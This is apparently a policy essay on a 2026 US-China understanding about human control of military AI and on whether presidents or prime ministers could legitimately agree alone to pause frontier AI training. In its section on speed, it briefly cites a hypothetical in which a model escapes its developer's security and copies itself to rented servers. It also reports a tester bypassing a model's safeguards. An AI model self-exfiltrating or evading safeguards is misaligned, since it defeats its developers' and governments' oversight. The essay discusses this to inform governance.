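The three versions would restrict militaries differently. Many warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor may react too slowly. A rule about any military decision would restrict those guns, while a rule about major operations would not. The third version covers only the launch of an operation, so once a general had approved one, it could run without further human involvement.

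"Involved" is also a weak word. Suppose an AI system proposes 300 targets and an officer approves the list in ten minutes, or two seconds per target. A human was involved but hardly decided. The understanding Biden and Xi reached in 2024 was narrower and clearer. As the South China Morning Post summarizes it, humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

China's official account does not confirm what Bessent said. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's version, but Xinhua presents it as Xi's view of what the countries should do and reports nothing specific about military operations. The only new agreement Xinhua reports is to draw up an action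 plan for the overall relationship.

A longer Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump") (Yang and Wang, 2026), adds that Trump named super intelligence, farm products and energy as fields for closer cooperation. It does not mention a military understanding either. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on AI safety, but the Chinese accounts do not support this claim.

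Bessent probably did not invent the understanding. He had handled the AI talks since before the September summit, and Beijing could easily have contradicted him. More likely, the leaders exchanged general remarks about human control, and each government reported them in the way that suited it. If so, Trump may think Xi made him a promise, while Xi does not think he did.

No text of the understanding appears to have been published in either country. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on November 28 that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could put something in writing.

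### What members of Congress asked for

Members of Congress had pressed the administration to negotiate on AI before the September summit. On September 18, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and 28 other Democrats wrote to Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) lists their four requests: shared safety standards and red lines, a permanent crisis channel, action to stop advanced AI from spreading to third parties, and contact between American and Chinese researchers.

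Five days later Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and 16 colleagues wrote to Trump. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* describes their letter as a call for a formal agreement on developing, testing and using the most advanced models. The senators wanted the talks to cover human control over autonomous systems, and they wanted technical means of verifying that both sides kept to any agreement.

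Within days the summit produced the crisis channel the House members had requested. The Shenzhen understanding, if Bessent described it correctly, resembles a red line on human control. But it has none of the verification the senators asked for, and it is hard to call a spoken exchange a formal agreement.

In the published descriptions and extracts, neither group asks for a vote in Congress on the result or a pause in AI development. "Formal agreement" could mean a treaty, an agreement approved by both houses, or a signed document with no legal force. The senators may have left this open deliberately. They were trying to persuade the president to negotiate, and a demand to approve the outcome could have given him a reason not to start. In 2015, by contrast, most members already distrusted Obama's talks with Iran and wanted the power to stop them.

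The letters are some evidence that the talks had support in Congress, but they came from only 29 House members, less than a tenth of the House, and 17 senators, about a sixth of the Senate. When they wrote, before the September summit, the leaders had publicly agreed only to hold talks, so the letters do not show that these members approved of any terms the leaders might reach.

| Commitment | Form | Text | Who announced it | Part played by legislatures |
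|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Non-binding declaration | One, public at once | The British government, as host | No vote required |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Treaty, binding once ratified and in force | One, public | The Council of Europe | Depends on each signatory's rules; the European Parliament must consent for the EU |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Agreement to hold talks | No joint text published | Bessent, then China's foreign ministry | None known |
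| Washington, September 2026 | Parallel statements | Two, nearly the same | Both governments | Some members of Congress asked for talks beforehand; no vote |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Apparently spoken | None published | Bessent, on television | No vote |

### Four questions about the Shenzhen understanding

Trump authorized the promise on the American side. He has a good claim to that power, because the president commands the armed forces and can order them to keep a human in charge of major operations. He does not need a statute to give that order or to tell Xi that he has given it. Congress has not voted on the promise, so its authority comes from Trump's office and his election in 2024. On the Chinese side, Xi spoke for a state whose citizens cannot vote him out, so the promise had no democratic authorization there.

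As far as is known, nobody outside the US and Chinese governments can read the commitment, and officials may not have a text either. Americans know what Bessent said on television. Chinese citizens who rely on the official accounts know less, only that Xi wants AI to remain under human control.

Trump is responsible for the promise, but he cannot run for president again. Congress could question Bessent, but he runs the Treasury, and the Pentagon would have to carry out the promise. Either leader could abandon it without telling anyone, and breaking it would be hard to detect because a missile looks the same on radar whether a person or a program chose its target. This is why the senators' request for verification mattered.

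*Whose duties at home does it change?* The understanding probably changes no one's duties outside the armed forces and their suppliers, and perhaps no one's at all. A Pentagon directive from 2012, revised in 2023, already required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." If the understanding requires no more than that, it illustrates Raustiala's point that governments can promise what they already do. If it requires more, someone has to turn Bessent's remarks into military orders, and neither government has announced any.

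A defender of the president can make a good case from these answers. The promise restrains only forces he already commands, costs taxpayers little or nothing, and takes no one's property. A cabinet member announced it within a day, whereas Parliament waited nearly two years to learn of Grey's letter. If the two governments had insisted on defining "major" and "autonomous" first, they might not have reached agreement yet, and even a vague promise to keep humans involved may make a catastrophic mistake slightly less likely.

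The critic's best reply is that somebody may come to rely on the promise. Suppose the American navy requires human approval before ships return fire in a large attack, because it expects the Chinese navy to do the same. If China has automated its response, the American ships lose seconds that could decide the battle. The understanding would then affect sailors' lives, and Congress would have good reason to ask exactly what Xi had agreed to. There is no public sign that either country has changed its forces in this way. Until one does, I think the lack of a text is a bigger problem than the lack of a vote.

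### Does the Case Act apply?

The amended Case Act could require the administration to disclose the understanding, but only under several conditions. Officials must write down and report binding agreements, including spoken ones. Although the State Department presumes agreements are binding, this one probably is not, because a general remark that humans should be involved is too imprecise to create much of a legal duty. Neither government has described it as binding.

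If the understanding is non-binding, officials had no duty to write it down, so there may be no document to send. Meeks could ask about it in writing, as his Senate counterpart did about the El Salvador arrangements in 2025, but if the understanding was only spoken, his request could not make it a written instrument.

If a written version exists, perhaps in notes the two sides exchanged, it would easily pass the test of significance, since Bessent ranked it among the main results of the trip. The administration could still claim the military exemption. Congress could reasonably answer that Trump made this promise himself, as part of his diplomacy with Xi, and that the exemption depends on whose authority the executive relied on rather than on whether the subject is military. No court has settled the point. The exemption would more clearly cover a memorandum that the Pentagon negotiated to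 put the understanding into effect.

The deadlines also make it too early to accuse anyone of hiding a text. Any instrument concluded on November 19 had to be sent to the State Department by December 4. If it took effect on the day of the meeting, the department would have until March 19, 2027, to publish it.

The September incident channel raises fewer problems, because both governments have at least published what they agreed. Two separate press statements may not count as an instrument, but any document setting out who staffs the channel and what they must report probably would. Congress should receive that document unless it also rests on military or intelligence powers. Members could then find out whether the United States has promised to warn China of a dangerous AI incident, or only to have a way of doing so.

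## Whether a president or prime minister could legitimately agree alone to limit AI development

A pact to limit AI development would need more authority than the Shenzhen understanding did. That understanding concerned armed forces under the president's command, but private companies, which no president commands, build the most advanced AI.

Suppose that after a serious AI accident, the American and Chinese presidents agree on a one-year pause. No company in either country may carry out a training run (the computation that creates a new model) of more than 10²⁶ operations, but companies can keep running their existing models. Each government can send inspectors into the other's large data centers. The two presidents sign that night without consulting a legislature, and the British prime minister accepts the same terms the next day.

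Some researchers want much stricter limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the limit in this example, possibly for decades. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 leading AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The treaty would also restrict research that makes powerful AI easier to build.

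### What the pause needs at home

An American president would claim the power to agree alone to a non-binding pause in AI development, but a binding one would probably need the approval of the Senate or both houses of Congress. A statute reproduced on the government's GovInfo site also forbids the executive to use acts of Congress to oblige the country to limit its armaments "in a militarily significant manner" without a treaty or further legislation. This restriction could apply if the pause covered the Pentagon's own training runs, though it is unclear whether an AI model counts as an armament.

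Stopping the companies is much harder. An executive order can direct government agencies, but, as the Institute for Law & AI explains, it is not a law. When Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 without a statute authorizing it, the Supreme Court ruled against him. A president who wants to halt a training run therefore needs an existing law that allows it.

The closest precedent is from June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal basis at least plausible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* was more doubtful, because a person who sends a question to a model receives an answer,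 not the model. Either way, export law gives the president little power to stop a company from training a model in Texas with American staff, because that company exports nothing.

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Biden used it to make companies report on their training runs, so it could help the government learn which companies were training which models. But Lawfare noted that its powers of compulsion were meant for steel mills and tank factories, and it would be unusual to use a production law to stop a company from producing something. The latest extension that Lawfare reported ran only through September 2026, so after that a president could use the law only if Congress had renewed it. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, surveyed these and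 other powers and concluded that a robust system of oversight would almost certainly need new legislation.

The president could instead ask the companies to stop. Two weeks after Commerce acted against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the government's framework "voluntary" in name only. The same pressure might well produce a pause among a handful of American companies. That kind of pause would be the hardest to challenge in court, since there might be no written order.

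Foreign inspectors need legal authority to enter private buildings without the owners' consent. Parliament in 1996 and Congress in 1998 passed laws to carry out the treaty banning chemical weapons. Both laws admit international inspectors to private plants, though the American one generally requires a warrant if the owner refuses. The pause would need similar laws for data centers. Scher and colleagues' draft obliges each government to pass or amend laws where necessary to punish banned research. If a president had already made that promise, Congress would be in much the same position as the House was over the Jay Treaty.

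The inspectors would also see things that companies and governments want to hide. Instruments outside a data center can measure its heat and power use, but Scher and colleagues think reasonable assurance would probably require some combination of cameras, devices on the chips and people inside. American law makes it a crime to steal trade secrets for a foreign government, but it would be hard to enforce against a Chinese inspector who had returned home, so the inspection rules would have to limit what inspectors can see.

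Agencies could probably pay the first inspectors from existing budgets, but a lasting inspectorate would need money from Congress or Parliament. Companies would bear most of the cost of the pause. A training run that uses 100,000 chips for 100 days at $2 per chip per hour costs $480 million. A company that stopped halfway would have $240 million of unfinished work, but it could save that work and resume a year later, so it would mainly lose time rather than property. In 2002 the US Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation, which suggests AI companies would struggle to get any.

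A British prime minister can sign an agreement to limit AI development under the royal prerogative, but signing it would not stop a company in London from training a model. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations, including bans on particular activities, when a serious emergency has happened or is about to. The regulations lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers could make new ones, but covering a full year would take 13 sets, and the emergency would have to continue throughout. To enforce limits for more than a few weeks, the government would in practice need an act of Parliament, which a prime minister with a majority could probably get quickly.

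### What the bills before Congress would add

By early December 2026, members of Congress had written three serious bills on the most advanced AI, but none had passed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would let an office in the Commerce Department limit how fast companies' models improve or restrict the "inputs to the development of frontier models." Computing power is an input, so this wording would probably cover the pause. Government evaluators would work inside the companies, but a Chinese inspector would presumably still need separate authority. Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, the president could not use those limits until July 2028.

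Emergency powers would be available much sooner. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes an authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger." A separate bill, reported in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. The MONITOR Act, the second of the three main bills, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This could keep a new model off the market but would not obviously stop anyone from training it.

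The third, the FRONTIER Act, has the most carefully designed emergency power, at least in the July 2026 version, which its sponsor has since revised. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend the development of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, so a one-year pause would take a provisional order and four final ones. Each renewal would require a new finding. The company could demand a hearing and go to court, and Congress would receive every order.

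These powers are poorly suited to the pause because the secretary would have to find that a particular model was dangerous, while the pause would cover runs that nobody had started, some of which might be fairly safe. The president would be stopping them because China had agreed to stop its own, which may be a good reason but is not the one the bill requires. A member who votes for the power to halt a dangerous model has not clearly agreed to halt safe ones as part of a deal with China. Congress could fix this by adding a clause that lets the secretary carry out a reciprocal pause, so that members would know they were voting for that power.

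### Speed and the size of the danger

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which a model escapes its developer's security measures and copies itself to many rented servers. Governments delete every copy, but they take the escape as a warning of worse to come, and some agree to restrict new training runs. Another model might escape while a leader spent six months getting such an agreement approved. Executives can act much faster. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and its models were offline that night.

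In this story, though, the immediate emergency is over before governments negotiate the limits. Deleting the copies could not have waited for a vote, but a year-long pause could start at once and go to the legislature within weeks, which is about as much delay as Locke's account of prerogative allows. Legislatures can also move fast when they are frightened. Congress took three days to authorize force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks, and Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 within a week. Neither law got much scrutiny, and presidents relied on the 2001 authorization for two decades, against groups that did not exist when it passed. A vote on a pause that ends after a year would carry less of that risk.

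The scale of the possible harm is a separate argument for letting a leader act alone. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent. If a leader could immediately remove even a small part of that risk, insisting on a vote first might seem absurd.

But the same paper warns that even a five-year pause might not be enough. The people who fear AI most do not expect a one-year pause to reduce the danger much, except as a first step. Their argument best supports a very long halt, which would mean giving up far more and which a leader could easily put to a vote after a short emergency pause. There is also little evidence that a one-year limit on large training runs is the right remedy, so it would probably fail Mittiga and Peter's test for bypassing democracy.

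### Secret evidence and expert judgment

The executive may have evidence that it cannot publish. If government testers found that a new model could shut down a power grid, a full public explanation might help somebody do it, and might also reveal how far ahead American companies are. These are good reasons to keep the evidence secret, but a pause in development could not stay secret for long, because hundreds of engineers would have to stop work. Bloomberg published the Commerce Department's confidential letter to Anthropic within four days.

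That dispute also shows why somebody outside the executive needs to see the evidence, since voters had no way to tell which of two incompatible accounts was right. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said a tester had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work, while Anthropic said the method was narrow and had turned up only a few minor flaws.

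Members of Congress are often no better informed. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told senators that neither lawmakers nor the public had "any meaningful insight into what these models can do." They therefore asked for binding federal standards and independent audits, so that knowledge of the models would no longer depend on what companies chose to share. A defender of executive discretion might instead conclude from the same lack of knowledge that legislators should leave the subject alone.

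The executive's expertise is patchy. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither Washington nor Beijing has one institution clearly in charge of evaluating advanced models. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the order against Anthropic had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. A president can claim the authority of experts only after consulting them. Even then, deciding how much risk to accept is partly a moral choice, as Dahl argued about nuclear weapons.

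### Mandate and motive

An elected president can argue that voters chose them to make decisions like whether to limit AI development. That argument would be strong if the president had campaigned on a pause. Trump campaigned in 2024 on something close to the opposite, promising to repeal Biden's AI order on the grounds that it hindered innovation. Voters expect presidents to change course when the facts change, but general trust in a president's judgment is weak justification for a new restriction on a whole industry.

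Presidents and prime ministers also have their own interests in AI. The Center for American Progress warns that a president who decides which models companies may release could hold back a rival of a company the president's family had invested in, or give one party early access to a model before an election. A pause in AI development would create similar opportunities, since somebody has to decide which training runs it covers and who gets an exemption.

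Military training runs are the most troubling case. Scher and colleagues would allow different inspection methods at different sites, partly because armed forces and intelligence agencies may refuse to admit outsiders. Two leaders negotiating alone could go further by stopping companies from training AI while letting their own agencies continue. Each government would then hold the newest AI without competition at home, and neither leader would have much reason to object.

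Defenders can answer that the people who now set the pace of AI development have interests too. Scher and colleagues warn that control of superintelligent AI could otherwise rest with one to ten people at a private company. Many citizens would rather trust a president, whom they can at least vote for. But a statute could spare them that choice by applying the pause to military runs and letting courts review exemptions.

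### How easily a pause can be undone

A one-year pause expires by itself, and if it is non-binding, the next president can drop it sooner. How easily a president could leave a binding pause depends on its exit terms. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that a country generally cannot withdraw from a treaty without a withdrawal clause, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Finke recommends letting countries withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Companies have built a frontier data center in about four months, so the countries in the pact would have time to react if an outsider started building one.

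The effects of the pause could outlast the agreement. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. During a 12-month pause, Chinese companies could close some or all of that gap with smaller, permitted training runs, and a later vote in Congress could not restore the lead. Developers might also spend the year buying chips and, on the day the pause ended, start bigger runs than they would otherwise have tried.

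Continuing AI development also has irreversible effects, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once criminals have copies of it. Voters never approved the present pace of development either. A leader who pauses development for a year probably keeps more options open than one who does nothing. This is the best democratic argument for acting alone, but it supports only a pause short enough that voters or legislators still have real choices when it ends.

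If an American president agreed alone, China would be opening its data centers in return for restraint that the next president could end on inauguration day. It could respond by admitting fewer inspectors or by secretly preparing to resume development. A president who wants full access to Chinese sites therefore has a practical reason to get Congress's support, apart from any duty to seek it.

### The sceptics' case against any pause

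Some critics would oppose the pause even if every member of Congress voted for it. *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, recommends talking to China but advises against signing an agreement. It argues that neither side could detect violations, so a side that complied would fall behind one that cheated. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited tonnage, which can be measured, but the size of an AI model is a poor guide to what it can do. A research program that breaks the rules also looks just like one that obeys them.

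This is a stronger objection to limits on research than to limits on training. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs thousands of specialized chips that only a few companies can make. But better methods reduce the operations needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year, according to figures that Scher and colleagues cite. By the end of the pause, a permitted run of 10²⁶ operations could therefore match one that would have needed three times as many at the start. To prevent this, governments would have to police research as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that few people can do such research and that they need computing power to test their ideas. Both facts would help inspectors. The paper also predicts that AI will automate much of the work, after which watching the human researchers would presumably reveal less.

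If R Street is right, a president who agreed to the pause alone would have imposed costs on American companies and gained nothing. Sceptics therefore have as much reason as supporters to want the inspection terms put to a legislature that can reject them. They might reply that they would prefer a president who never signs, but that is also a decision about everyone's safety, and a president can make it without a vote.

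### Letters, polls and silence

A leader who has not held a vote may claim that the country agrees anyway. Letters from members of Congress, like those of September 2026, would not prove that claim even if they requested a pause, because the members would have signed before seeing any terms. Such letters still help a negotiator judge what Congress might approve.

Polls include people whom letters leave out. Hashim and colleagues report a December 2026 poll in which American voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. Finke thinks public support for limits is plausible in the United States and Britain, but notes that little data exists for most other countries. A poll can show that the general idea is popular, which helps answer opponents who claim that a leader is defying the public, but it is much weaker evidence of support for a particular pact. Someone who wants AI to slow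 down may still object to Chinese inspectors in a Texas data center, or change her mind on hearing that the Pentagon is exempt.

Congress's silence can help establish that a president had the authority to act alone. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld presidential orders that suspended Americans' legal claims against the Iranian government as part of the agreement that had freed American hostages in Iran. The Court relied partly on Congress's long acceptance of such settlements and on its failure to object to this one. Congress knew the terms and had seen many similar agreements. It has never seen an agreement to pause AI development, so its silence about one would be weaker evidence of approval.

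Members may also say nothing because they want to avoid blame, or because they know they could not override a veto. Zhang and Kim (2026) note in *A Congress Reacting to an Executive-Led U.S.-China Relationship* that Congress often set the agenda on China during the past decade, but they describe it as now reacting to the executive. A legislature that has lost the initiative may stay silent even when it disapproves. Silence is better evidence of consent when the law defines in advance what silence will mean, and when members have the text, time to read it and a real chance to force a vote.

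### People who have no vote

Even if Congress approved the pause unanimously, most of the people it affects would have no say. Finke assumes that the important risks from AI threaten all of humanity, including people in countries that build none. Kenyans can't vote in American elections, but they could die in a disaster that began in an American data center, or from a disease that a delayed model would have helped to cure. Scher and colleagues would begin with a governing council of the United States and China, since those two could do most to stop dangerous AI development. Other powerful countries might join later. This arrangement is realistic, but at first about 190 countries would be subject to rules written by the United States and China.

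A president might argue that legislators care too much about jobs in their own districts and that a quick deal would serve the rest of the world better. A quick deal might do that, but two leaders could also agree on a pause that kept the best AI for themselves, and foreigners would have no way to punish them. Publishing the terms would at least let other governments object on behalf of their citizens or offer to join.

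Future people can't object to a decision about limiting AI, even though it affects them. If AI destroys humanity, they will never exist, and if a halt lasts too long, they may inherit diseases that AI could have ended. Nobody has a good claim to vote on their behalf, and a president's claim is no better than a legislator's. Since 2016, Wales has had a commissioner whose job is to make public bodies consider the long-term effects of their decisions. The commissioner can advise and criticize but cannot veto anything, which seems about right because the future people she represents cannot correct her.

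### Arrangements between a signature and a treaty vote

If a one-year pause took as long to ratify as the Council of Europe's AI convention, the year could end before the pause took effect. The table compares faster ways to authorize a pause.

| Design | When the pause could start | What could stay secret | Who would consent to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority in advance, within limits | At once | Evidence and negotiations | The legislature, to the limits but not the final terms |
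| Report and wait | After 30 days or so | Evidence, if committees see it in private | The legislature, weakly, by not objecting |
| Closed committee review | Within days | Evidence, and for a short time the terms | A few legislators, or nobody if they can only advise |
| Emergency agreement that lapses unless ratified | At once | Evidence | The legislature, by voting on the actual terms |
| Citizens' assembly | After several months | Very little | Nobody formally; a sample of citizens advises |

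Suppose Congress authorized the president to pause AI training runs above 10²⁶ operations for up to a year, on condition that China accepted equal inspections and that both countries' armed forces took part. The president could then sign an agreement immediately, and members of Congress would know roughly what they had agreed to. But China could read the statute and see the most the president could offer.

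If a pact to limit AI had a waiting period like the one in the 2015 Iran review act, a company expecting a ban in 30 days would have a strong reason to start its largest training run immediately. To prevent this, the ban would have to cover runs that began after the leaders signed, and companies would need to know this on the day of signing. Congress would also need a way to stop the pact without overriding a veto, which it lacked under the 2015 act.

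Committees that meet in private are good at testing secret evidence. American presidents can already limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight congressional leaders. Those leaders could have asked to see proof that Fable was dangerous, but they could not have told their colleagues what they saw. Their agreement would have been a poor substitute for a vote on what companies may do for a year.

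An emergency agreement could start a pause at once and end it after, say, 60 days unless both houses approved it, which would put the burden on the leader who wanted it to continue. International law allows this, since governments can agree to apply a treaty provisionally before they ratify it. Members would still feel some pressure to approve a pause already under way, but China would have known from the start that they might refuse. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would also have lapsed, but the executive could have renewed them on its own finding, so the deadline would have forced officials to reconsider them without giving Congress a vote.

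Citizens' assemblies are too slow for the first decision. In 2020 Climate Assembly UK, commissioned by six House of Commons committees, brought 108 people together over six weekends to hear evidence and make recommendations. A similar group could spend the middle of the year considering whether to extend the pause. Its members would hear objections that poll respondents rarely hear, although a group that small, chosen by lot, cannot bind everybody else.

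Congress could combine several of these designs. A statute could allow the president to start a reciprocal 60-day pause, give a committee the secret evidence in the first week, and require a vote of both houses to extend the pause by ten months. China might refuse to open its most sensitive data centers for a pause that could end so soon. In that case, the two governments could begin with a few sites and add the rest after the vote.
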